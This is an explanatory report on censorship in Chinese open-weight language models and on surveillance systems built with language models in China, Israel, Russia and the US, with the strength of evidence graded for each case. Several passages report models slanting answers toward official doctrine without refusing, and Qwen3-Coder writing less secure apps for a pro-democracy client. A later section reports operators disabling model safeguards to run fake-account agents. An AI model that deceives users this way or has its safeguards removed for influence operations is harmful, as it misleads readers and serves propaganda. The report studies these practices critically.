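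Most researchers measure censorship by asking models questions and tallying the responses. For a February 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, researchers put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more factual errors. All the models refused more often when the questions were in Chinese, but whether a model came from China mattered more than the language of the question. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17 to 41 percent of the topics. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

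Counting refusals alone would miss much of this censorship. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. One would expect this from a standard that limits refusals as well as forbidden answers. Such answers also make the censorship harder to notice, since a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

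However, the censorship is far from complete. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and listed the documented abuses. Chinese models were more critical in English than in Chinese, and generally became more critical when told that a company in the United States was using them. They tended to lean less towards Beijing when running as coding agents than when answering as plain chatbots. Any single percentage given for a model's censorship therefore depends heavily on how the tester asked.

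### What the filter blocks

The filter matters mainly because it can mislead testers. Someone who asks DeepSeek a question on its website is testing the model and the filter together, and may attribute the filter's censorship to the model's weights.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues separated the two in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each version five times on Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, which let them see text that never appeared on the screen.

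The services blocked material when a question arrived, when the model searched the web, and while it was answering. All except Baidu's chatbot very consistently blocked questions. The services blocked answers much less consistently, perhaps because a model words its answer differently each time. Sometimes the server sent almost the whole answer to the user's computer before replacing it with an error message. The model had written the answer, so a downloaded copy of the model might well have given it.

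Such filters were still in use in late 2026. For *The answers that disappear* (2026), AIthropology Lab asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China, and twice saw text appear and then vanish. When the lab asked DeepSeek whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, the model opened reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism", and its visible reasoning then called for "factual and balanced information".

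Running a model locally avoids this filter but doesn't remove censorship from the model itself. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the open-weight Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found them broadly censored on topics critical of China. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese and inconsistent in Finnish. Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max also returned many errors, which SpeechMap interpreted as a further layer of censorship around the hosted model.

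### What remains after users modify a model

People have been undoing this fine-tuning for years, by fine-tuning the model again or changing selected weights directly. Willison (2024) quotes a tester who found little or no Chinese censorship left in some modified versions of Qwen2.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports recent figures from two companies that publish modified models. Interpretic AI put the questions from the *PNAS Nexus* paper to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and published its results in October 2026. The original model gave censored answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions, or 86.7 percent, and Interpretic's edited version did so for four. Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder, a model for programmers, with 500 questions of its own. The share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4 percent after Hirundo retrained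 the model.

Hirundo also helps organisations evaluate and fix open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to find a large problem and an effective fix. Nobody outside the two companies had replicated either result by the start of November. Interpretic used an unnamed language model as the judge and has not published its method or code. It also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

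Hirundo also had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Nearly half of the apps written for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. This would matter to activists who use the model to build their own tools. But Hirundo had picked the programming task with the clearest gap out of 11, and says it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. After retraining, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

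A refusal is probably easier to remove than a slant. Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models gave answers that matched Beijing's position less often than the originals did, but that the original slant could still appear. This fits with how the models were made, because a model retrained to answer a question it used to refuse still draws on its original training data. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training texts without damaging the model.

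Another option is to train a new model on the old one's answers, which is called distillation. The company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. It designed the new model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little about politics. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says they are not based on Chinese ones.

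Modified models could also be useful to the police, because an unmodified model may refuse to discuss a banned essay that an officer wants summarized frankly. There is no documented case of an agency choosing a modified model for this reason, so this use is only *possible*.

### Do exported models spread censorship?

Qwen's reach is the main reason for concern. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) counts more than 460 Qwen models and over 300,000 versions derived from them. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) names Airbnb and Uber among the companies that use Qwen and reports that the model doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency,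 warns of "a Trojan horse for Chinese external propaganda".

These numbers measure how widely the weights have spread, not how many people have read a censored answer. One company's servers may download the same file many times. A business that uses Qwen to sort complaints or write code may never ask it about Hong Kong. Many derived models have also had further training (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025, *Exporting Ideologies via AI*), so they may not answer as the original does.

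The censorship doesn't seem to deter users either. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes a prediction by the China scholar Xu Chenggang that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made that look wrong. Perhaps users know about the censorship and don't mind, or perhaps they rarely ask the questions that would reveal it, in which case the models would be poor vehicles for propaganda.

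The closest evidence from real users comes from one of Waight's studies, which used questions people had actually put to chatbots and again found that answers about China were more favourable in Chinese. However, it tested American commercial models and measured their answers rather than the effect on readers. The tests therefore establish that censorship is present in the downloaded weights, but they don't show that it has changed what people abroad believe. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), urges governments to base policy on how people actually use these models, which is where evidence is most lacking.

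The slant may be most likely to reach ordinary users through work that nobody considers political. Ozerov found that in some routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did this too. Someone who asked for a sales map or a list of shipping destinations could pass on the wording without asking about Taiwan's status.

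## Which Chinese police and security systems are known to use open-weight models?

Chinese police forces, prosecutors and detention centres have announced that they use DeepSeek, an open-weight model. Most of these announcements concern ordinary crime and administration. The clearest evidence linking an open-weight model to political surveillance is computer code that references Llama, a model from the American company Meta. OpenAI found the code but could not tell whether anyone had used it.

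### The Qianyue monitoring tool

In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. The users wrote in Chinese, worked mainland office hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They mainly promoted and reviewed surveillance tools, and OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) is named after this activity.

The users had ChatGPT write what read like sales descriptions for a product they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these descriptions, it collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and picked out conversations about Chinese politics and society, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests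 in Germany, Britain, the US and elsewhere.

If a Uyghur group in Munich announced a rally on Facebook, a tool like this would collect the post, and the language model would classify it as a call to protest and summarise it in Chinese, with the time and place. An official who reads no German could then decide whether to send someone to photograph the crowd. The users' other requests suggest that they were interested in such events. They asked ChatGPT to translate screenshots of English-language documents, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

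A separate account in the group asked ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often referred to "llama3.1:8b", run through Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own computer. This version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a good laptop. The same account also worked on code for analysing malware, and referred to Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model. OpenAI does not state that either model ran the monitoring tool.

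The case became public only because someone asked a closed model for help with software built around an open model. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and it could not see "whether, how, or where" the code was deployed. It suggests that operators of any open-source models involved could help assess the operation's impact. But if the code ran through Ollama on the user's own machine, the user was the only operator, and Meta would have had no logs to check.

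Based on the code, Qianyue counts as *in development* with an open-weight model. The deliveries to embassies and agents count only as *reported*, because the evidence for them is the users' own claims, which OpenAI could not verify. The users also had reasons to exaggerate, since they were writing sales material and the account that worked on the code also wrote what looked like an end-of-year performance review. The review mentioned phishing emails written for unnamed clients in China, which suggests that the account's user more likely worked for a contractor than for a government office. It is not known whether any agency bought the tool.

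### DeepSeek in policing and detention

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks Chinese local governments began announcing that they had adopted it. In February, Hangzhou said it had added R1 to its City Brain to help process data. A city brain combines a city's cameras, sensors and records so that officials can monitor everything from traffic to crime. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police version in Hangzhou had already recognised a fugitive's face on the street by 2020, years before the city added R1, and officers arrested the man within 17 minutes.

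The public security bureau of Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, gave more detail in a WeChat post that same month. It said its platform, which includes DeepSeek, could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" to help decide where to send officers. The platform draws on surveillance video and sensors. If the bureau used R1, which accepts only text, other software would have had to turn the footage into text records, such as a number plate, a place and a time, before R1 could search or summarise them.

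Police in Yueyang, a city in Hunan, and in Sichuan province made similar announcements in February and March. The uses they mentioned included predicting risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. These statements confirm that the bureaus adopted DeepSeek but do not show how much it changed their work. A bureau could truthfully announce that it had "integrated" DeepSeek even if officers used it only to draft reports. Ryan and colleagues warn that both agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, because national policy rewards them for appearing advanced.

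A system can also be very intrusive without a language model. Shanghai's Pudong district has one of the best-known city brains, which was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. A 2023 procurement document for a town in the district included a requirement for software to detect gathering crowds and raise an alarm. Image recognition can do this, and Pudong has not announced how it uses language models, if it does.

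The best evidence of local deployment is a March 2025 report that a compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan had deployed DeepSeek. The centre's system combines inmates' files, records of conversations and data on their behaviour, and is supposed to profile each person, write a correction plan and warn staff of "abnormal emotional fluctuations". The report is good evidence that the centre runs the model on its own machines. It is much weaker evidence that the system can detect an inmate's emotional state, and inmates have little chance to challenge a mistake.

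Other agencies, such as the Fujian prison administration, might rent DeepSeek from a Chinese cloud company instead of deploying it locally. This would still depend on open weights, because a company other than DeepSeek can host the model only if it has a copy of the weights.

### Prosecutors and the cost of disagreeing

The Shanghai procuratorate, which prosecutes crimes in the city, says it began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. It added an unnamed model in 2024 and DeepSeek in March 2025. The resulting system reviews evidence and recommends sentences.

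The system also creates extra work for prosecutors who disagree with it. A prosecutor who wants to ask for probation when the system recommends prison, or to drop a case when it recommends prosecution, has to explain the decision, fill in an approval form and send it to a senior official. Ryan and colleagues do not describe a similar check on prosecutors who accept the recommendation. A busy prosecutor therefore has a reason to agree with the system even when its answer looks doubtful.

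DeepSeek's role is hard to isolate because the public description does not separate the work of the three models. The procuratorate also started the project two years before adding DeepSeek. Its announcement covers "common case types", so it confirms that an open-weight model is used in criminal prosecutions, but not that one is used in cases about political speech.

The Shanghai system probably works alongside the older 206 System, which the Chinese company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. The 206 System combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, and estimates how dangerous a suspect is to society. Two academics who received inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a person's occupation, assets and credit history, to advise on arrest and detention. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing the data or method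 behind it. Defence lawyers would struggle to examine a recommendation even if the system used an open model such as DeepSeek, which anyone can download and test, because the recommendation also depends on police files and instructions that only the prosecutors have.

Prosecutors in Guizhou, a province in the south-west, began using DeepSeek in 2025 and have promoted it enthusiastically, but the available description does not include the tasks they use it for. In Anhui, prosecutors launched an iFlyTek system in April 2025 for cases of theft, intentional injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving. It reportedly cuts case review time by 50 to 70 percent. The account of the Anhui system does not include the name of its model.

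iFlyTek sells its own language model, Spark, which 89 judicial bodies were using by October 2024, three months before R1 came out. This complicates the claim that open weights brought language models into Chinese criminal justice. Agencies could already buy one from a Chinese company that had supplied the police for years. DeepSeek gave them another option, probably a cheaper one, and they took it up quickly.

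### Tenders and police research

Public contracts are of limited help because they tend to describe a service without naming the model it uses. In August 2025, for example, Shanghai's high court hired an iFlyTek subsidiary to maintain the 206 System for another year. The contract's title identifies the system and the work, but not whether the system now includes a language model.

Police researchers are also building their own models. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026) describes a paper that a team at the Criminal Investigation Police University of China published in May 2026. The team wanted to study Chinese-language sites on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity. Ordinary collection programs failed because the sites required logins, used puzzles to block bots, and kept changing their defences. The researchers built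 a system that divided up the work of logging in, listing pages and downloading images, then trained a model to translate and assess the material.

The team gathered real material, but a research paper does not establish that police forces use the model in investigations, so the model belongs in the *in development* grade. It is unclear whether the researchers started from an open-weight model. Their stated subject is illegal trade, but their collection method would also work on a hidden forum where people discuss politics. There is no evidence that the team has used it for this.

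### Models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

China's Uyghurs number about 12 million, its Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each, and its ethnic Koreans 1.7 million. Together they make up less than 2 percent of the population, and many can't read their group's language, partly because the government has cut back teaching in it. Companies therefore earn little by making a model good at Tibetan, and they have far less Tibetan than Chinese text to train on. According to Ryan and colleagues, commercial models were weak in these languages as a result, so censorship systems built on Chinese-language models could not filter posts written by millions of people.

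This explanation is weak for Korean and much stronger for Uyghur and Tibetan. Companies around the world have a good reason to support Korean because of South Korea, so a censor could probably read Korean posts with an ordinary commercial model.

The state funds these models because the market does not. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up the laboratory at Minzu University that is developing models in all four languages. A second centre at the university, which works under the ministry and the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, has received money from the ministry and a national social science fund for projects that include tracking topics as they move between Tibetan and Chinese posts. In June 2025 the Communist Party committee and city government of Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, announced a project to develop Tibetan language models and encourage their use.

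The laboratory says on its website that monitoring public opinion online has become urgent because people "with ulterior motives" spread false information to undermine ethnic unity. Its researchers collect text, pictures, emoticons and videos from minority regions, and want to build a platform that finds topics, tracks how they spread, measures the feelings behind them and warns officials early. The website describes the same work for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure. More than a million people speak Uyghur in Central Asia and Turkey, and India and Nepal have Tibetan-speaking communities, so a model that reads these languages inside China could also read exiles' posts.

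Other projects have broader aims. Lhasa's announcement mentions "high-quality development" as well as "long-term stability". A Tibetan model could also help patients understand their doctors. When a government translation bureau released speech software for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020, an official said it "built bridges for communication". The same software can also translate conversations for police who are listening in.

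Fergus Ryan, the Australian study's lead author, went further in a March 2026 CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. He said that the state sees these languages as a security vulnerability, and described platforms that scan Tibetan and Uyghur text, audio and video for dissent, religious activity and cultural advocacy. However, the laboratory presents such a platform only as a goal, and according to the study, the state is developing this kind of analysis and in some cases already testing it. The grade therefore remains *in development*.

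None of these projects identifies the model it started from. They may have downloaded a model such as Qwen and fine-tuned it on Tibetan text, which would probably be the cheapest method. In September 2025, the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, published a notice seeking a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. The notice suggests that the model already existed and that the company could run it on servers of its choice. It doesn't show whether the weights are public or what the company wanted the model for.

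The gap in commercial models may also be closing. Ryan and colleagues mention a 2025 government service platform in Khorgos, on the border with Kazakhstan, that uses DeepSeek and can respond in Uyghur, Kazakh, Chinese and Russian. Answering a question about a permit is easier than noticing a political hint in a poem, but models have improved greatly since then. If a new open-weight model reads Uyghur well, the police can download it without waiting for the laboratory.

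For now, the gap also limits what AI can do to enforce China's Ethnic Unity Law of 2026. But the gap doesn't protect a Tibetan who complains in Chinese about the closure of a village school, because any good Chinese model can read the post. All the projects described here began before the law, so it did not create the demand for minority-language models.

### Profiling people abroad

In November 2026, news sites reported that China was using AI to watch ethnic Chinese people around the world. The Russian report *Китай устроил массовую ИИ-слежку за своими гражданами по всему миру* (CNews, 2026) says in its headline that China was conducting mass AI surveillance to recruit people as spies, and credits the story to Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site. The original source appears to be NetAskari, the newsletter that discovered the leaked censorship dataset. *China's other semiconductor "spy"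 story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) credits NetAskari with first exposing the database.

The documents come from Jinan University in Guangzhou. In 2021, the university formally set up a "big data center" on the orders of the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that cultivates influence among people outside the party, including ethnic Chinese abroad. Five of the documents concern the semiconductor industry. According to Feng and Tatlow, the centre found more than 12,000 chip professionals through LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter. It identified about 440 of them as ethnic Chinese, then chose 11 "leading talents". The documents map the professional contacts of one target at a Taiwanese company and recommend approaching such people through alumni groups and hometown associations.

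The use of AI is the least supported part of the story. CNews presents the system as based on AI, but Feng and Tatlow write only that the centre was "presumably using AI", and name no model. A language model would be good at comparing job histories or guessing from a name and a biography whether someone is ethnically Chinese, but a few researchers with a list of surnames and a patent database could do much the same for 12,000 people. The profiling is therefore *reported*, and the use of a language model, open-weight or not, is only *possible*.

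These five documents are also about recruitment, not silencing critics, though a file on someone's employer, friends and political attitudes would be useful for either purpose. According to other documents in the collection, senior officials have read them, and the state security service in Guangdong is a frequently named reader. Feng and Tatlow could not confirm this, though they find it plausible.

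This database is different from another that NetAskari discovered, which tracks foreigners inside China. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* describes a test version of that system for the police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, partly filled with real people's data. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that it held files on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, including passport photographs. The system's known sources include facial recognition at ski resorts and seat numbers on trains, neither of which needs a language model.

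GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, seems closer to using generative AI in practice. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that their team at Vanderbilt University found a set of GoLaxy's internal documents in August 2025. The company claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. The New York Times, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, reported that GoLaxy had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. According to the documents, its AI personas can hold what feels like a real conversation and adapt what they write to the target's beliefs and weaknesses.

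This combines surveillance with propaganda, because the persona's messages are based on the profile. The claims about how convincing the personas are come from the company. The Times described GoLaxy's active operations as apparently confined to the Indo-Pacific. GoLaxy's use of AI is *reported*, but the quoted passages do not name the model behind the personas, so its documents can't yet count as evidence for open-weight models in particular.

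US officials have since connected open-weight models to other influence campaigns. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Iran, China and groups in Israel used downloadable Chinese models to run hundreds of AI agents, which opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts. The operators had usually turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. The officials spoke anonymously, so this too is *reported*. A model that only reads other people's posts, as Qianyue was supposed to, leaves almost no traces for outsiders to investigate, unlike fake accounts on Facebook or X.

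The table covers the main systems. Some entries list DeepSeek as open-weight without giving a version because the agency named only the developer, which publishes its models' weights.

| System | Task | Model | Openness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qianyue | Finding political posts and calls to protest abroad | Llama 3.1 8B, named in code | Open-weight | Tool in development; deliveries to officials reported |
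| Hangzhou City Brain | Processing city data | DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | Confirmed |
| Weiyuan police | Tracing suspects and vehicles, deploying officers | DeepSeek | Open-weight | Use confirmed; abilities reported |
| Wuhan drug rehabilitation centre | Profiling inmates, planning treatment, warning staff | DeepSeek, deployed locally | Open-weight | Use confirmed; abilities reported |
| Fujian prisons | Mapping prisoners' contacts and risks | DeepSeek | Open-weight | Use confirmed; abilities reported |
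| Shanghai prosecutors | Reviewing evidence, recommending sentences | DeepSeek and two other models | DeepSeek open-weight; others unknown | Confirmed |
| Guizhou prosecutors | Casework, details unknown | DeepSeek | Open-weight | Confirmed |
| Anhui prosecutors | Reviewing common criminal cases | iFlyTek system, model unknown | Unknown | Use confirmed; time savings reported |
| Police university's dark-web tool | Translating and assessing hidden sites | Specially trained model, origin unknown | Unknown | In development |
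| Minzu University platform | Monitoring opinion in minority languages | Its own models, origin unknown | Unknown | In development |
| China Mobile's Tibetan model | Unknown | Tibetan language model | Unknown | In development |
| Jinan University database | Profiling ethnic Chinese professionals abroad | None named | Unknown | Profiling reported; language model possible |
| Zhangjiakou platform | Tracking foreigners in China | None named | Unknown | In development |
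| GoLaxy | Profiling targets, running AI personas | Unknown | Unknown | Reported |

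## What is documented outside China?

Israel's military, Russia's internet regulator and US immigration agencies have built or bought AI systems that filter internet traffic or read people's messages, posts and records. The evidence that these systems exist is fairly good, and some of it is official, but there is much less evidence about which models they use. Of the systems below, only Genie, an Israeli army chatbot, is reported to build on open-source models, a label that usually means open-weight. Genie searches the army's own operational records, not civilians' messages.

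### Israel's model for spoken Arabic

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's cyber and electronic intelligence unit, was training a large language model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. The article came from a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described it at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv, where he claimed to lead it.

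The army set up a team to explore generative AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Sayedoff recalled an early hope that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. But OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it build the model into an offline system, although the army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Existing models also did not understand the Arabic dialects people speak on the phone, only the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents. According to The Jerusalem Post, many open-source models shared this weakness with commercial ones, so downloading one would not have been enough.

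The unit already had data that other developers lacked. One source said that the training material came to 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Another source said that even a call in which someone says they are waiting outside the school was "gold", because the internet contains so little everyday spoken Arabic. After the attacks of October 2023, reservists from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs joined the unit and provided the expertise.

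The unit may well have started from an open-weight model. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, so 100 billion would be a small amount for building a model from scratch but plenty for teaching an existing one a dialect. However, the investigation does not identify a starting model, so this is only an inference, and the case is not evidence about open weights.

Ori Goshen, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, said that officers could ask such a system whether two people had ever met. Training on phone calls would help a model understand the dialect, but no model can reliably recall one conversation out of millions, so the system would probably have to search the archive for relevant transcripts and pass them to the model. Goshen conceded that language models' answers often make no sense.

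The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it or how it would be used. The army declined to answer specific questions. The evidence supports a grade of *in development*.

Unit 8200's smaller language models may matter more, because the same investigation found that they are already in use. They transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. One flags Palestinians who use words that suggest "troublemaking". According to two sources, the models help the army find people who express anger at the occupation as well as people who want to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders who know no Arabic can read the translations and choose whom to arrest without waiting for the unit's linguists. One source said that sometimes "it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

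These accounts come from anonymous insiders speaking to one group of journalists, so the use is *reported*, and it is unknown whether the models are open-weight. The sources considered the number of arrests in the West Bank a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy. A more accurate model would not help someone whom the army arrests for an angry remark that the software interpreted correctly.

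The army runs a language-model chatbot called Genie on its own closed network. Wullman, in *Like ChatGPT, only secret*, explains that its developers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the relevant ones to a model along with the question. A commander might ask which unit first raided Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital, and Genie would find the answer in the army's records and cite its sources. This method let the army use open-source models, which Wullman does not name, instead of paying to train its own.

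If the archive contained transcripts of phone calls, much the same software could answer questions about civilians. Wullman does not suggest that the army has done this with Genie, so this use is only *possible*.

Two other accounts of the Israeli army's use of AI mention no language model. Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026) describes a documentary in which 24 Israeli military and intelligence figures testify about how the army combined mass surveillance of Gaza with AI to choose people to kill. +972 Magazine describes Lavender, a program that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants because they shared characteristics with known ones. The army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, yet sources described the human check on its choices as a "rubber stamp".

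### Russia's traffic filter

Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, has spent 2.27 billion rubles (about $29 million) on a filter that uses machine learning. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), which relays reporting by Forbes Russia, attributes the figure to the regulator's planning document. According to the document, the filter runs a "Russian-made model" on the regulator's own infrastructure. The document doesn't name the model, though Forbes Russia had earlier expected it to be Astra AI, from the Russian company Astra Group.

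Roskomnadzor's filter is probably not a language model. In The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026), the researcher Dmitry Kuteynikov said its main task is to estimate from outward signs whether someone is using a tool to get around blocking. A VPN, for example, encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another server. The filter can't read the encrypted traffic, but the size and timing of the packets may reveal the VPN. Another expert, Leonid Konik, said that Roskomnadzor currently uses a neural network to recognise such signatures.

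Ukraine's intelligence service made a broader claim in *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026), saying that the planned filter would also analyse text, images, video and audio. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and its intelligence service made the claim in January, months before reports that the filter was in place. Encryption would also prevent a network filter from reading most of that material. The official document confirms the filter, but it is at most *possible* that a language model reads Russians' messages on the network.

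A language model would be useful for maintaining the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor's list of banned web pages, since a person or program has to read a page to decide whether it belongs there. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026) reports that the regulator blocked 1.289 million pages that year, 59 percent more than in 2024. They included 170,300 items with LGBTQ+ themes and more than 93,000 about ways to get around the blocking. Kommersant reported in April 2024 that Roskomnadzor planned to use AI to maintain the list. Meduza's summary of that report does not mention a model, and the plan is not proof that the regulator went ahead.

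If Roskomnadzor does use a Russian language model, the model may still be built on open weights from a Chinese company, even if it runs in a Russian data centre. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) traces several prominent Russian models to Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex used the weights of a Qwen2.5 model to build YandexGPT 5 Pro, the bank T-Bank built T-Pro and T-Lite on Qwen, and the telecoms group MTS built Cotype on it. Sber, the state-controlled bank, says it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, though its engineers modelled the design on DeepSeek's.

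### US border and immigration agencies

The American evidence is unusually solid because the US Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its uses of AI. According to the 2025 inventory, US Customs and Border Protection has had a tool for analysing social media since January 2025. The tool helps officers decide whom to inspect further and whom to admit to the country.

The DHS entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes targeted searches. An officer looks up a traveller, and the tool searches public sources, translates text, recognises objects in images and returns possible matches. It may also find other accounts, phone numbers or email addresses unknown to the agency. An analyst then compares these with government records to look for "derogatory information". An old post in Arabic could reach an officer who reads only English, and a phone number in the traveller's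 profile could lead to other records.

The tool comes from a vendor, NexisXplore, and the inventory does not list the model it uses. DHS classes the tool as natural language processing, a field that includes software much older than large language models, so the tool may not use one. Use of the tool is confirmed, but it is unknown whether any model in it is open-weight.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, uses large language models. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a system that the American data-analysis company Palantir has supplied since May 2025. When someone submits a tip online, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list so that staff can get to urgent tips sooner. The model does much the same job as the one in the leaked Chinese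 dataset, but it sorts accusations that people have chosen to send to the police rather than a population's posts.

Another Palantir system uses a language model to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. According to the DHS inventory, officers check the results before deciding what to do.

DHS says only that the models in both Palantir systems are "commercially available" and have not been further trained on the agency's data. This suggests closed models such as GPT or Claude, but they could be open-weight, since companies sell access to those too. Both uses are confirmed, but they are not evidence about the use of open-weight models.

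ICE may be planning to monitor people more widely. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE* summarises a *reported* plan for continuous monitoring, with deadlines for results and technology from companies such as Palantir and ShadowDragon. It also cites the American Immigration Council, which found that DHS and ICE had moved functions into large vendors' platforms that combine social-media monitoring with tools such as ID scanning and device analysis. As more of the work moves into such platforms, readers will learn even less about the models from an inventory that names only the vendor.

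### Egypt, Iran and other countries

*How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) reports that Egypt scans six platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, for 26 topics that range from defamation of religion to calls for protest. The list resembles the Chinese list of 38 categories, but the paper names no model. It also calls X "Twitter", a name the company dropped in 2023, so the system may be older than current language models and depend on keywords or classifiers.

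For Iran, the most relevant evidence concerns propaganda. US officials told reporters that Iranian operators used downloadable Chinese models to run fake accounts. Operators who can do that could also have a model search protesters' posts for names and meeting places, but the officials' account doesn't show that they have, so use against protesters is only *possible*. Anthropic's threat report also describes cases from Iran and Mali, but these involve Claude, which is not an open-weight model.

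Some other examples of "AI surveillance" have little to do with text. The Human Rights Foundation's newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*, reports that police in Pakistan's capital met to discuss expanding surveillance in the city, where the existing network uses face recognition and tracks vehicles. It also reports that a university lecturer in Nigeria urged the government to adopt China's model of AI surveillance. The Nigerian case is only a proposal, and the newsletter connects neither case to a language model.

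Intelligence agencies in democracies are also interested in language models. According to +972 Magazine, the CIA has built a ChatGPT-like tool to analyse public information, and British agencies are developing their own models. The magazine does not name the models. Former American and British officials told the journalists that Israeli intelligence was taking greater risks with AI than their own countries' agencies.

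Harrison and Wisniak (2026) warn in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* that technology companies disclose so little that it is often hard to tell whether a government is using AI at all, let alone how. Their survey deliberately mixes real and hypothetical cases, so a use that appears in it is not necessarily documented.

| System | What it reads | Model | Openness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
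| Unit 8200's large model | Intercepted Arabic conversations | Origin unknown | Unknown | In development in late 2024 |
| Unit 8200's smaller models | Intercepted Arabic conversations | None named | Unknown | Reported |
| Israeli army's Genie | The army's operational records | Open-source models, not named | Reportedly open | Use confirmed; openness reported |
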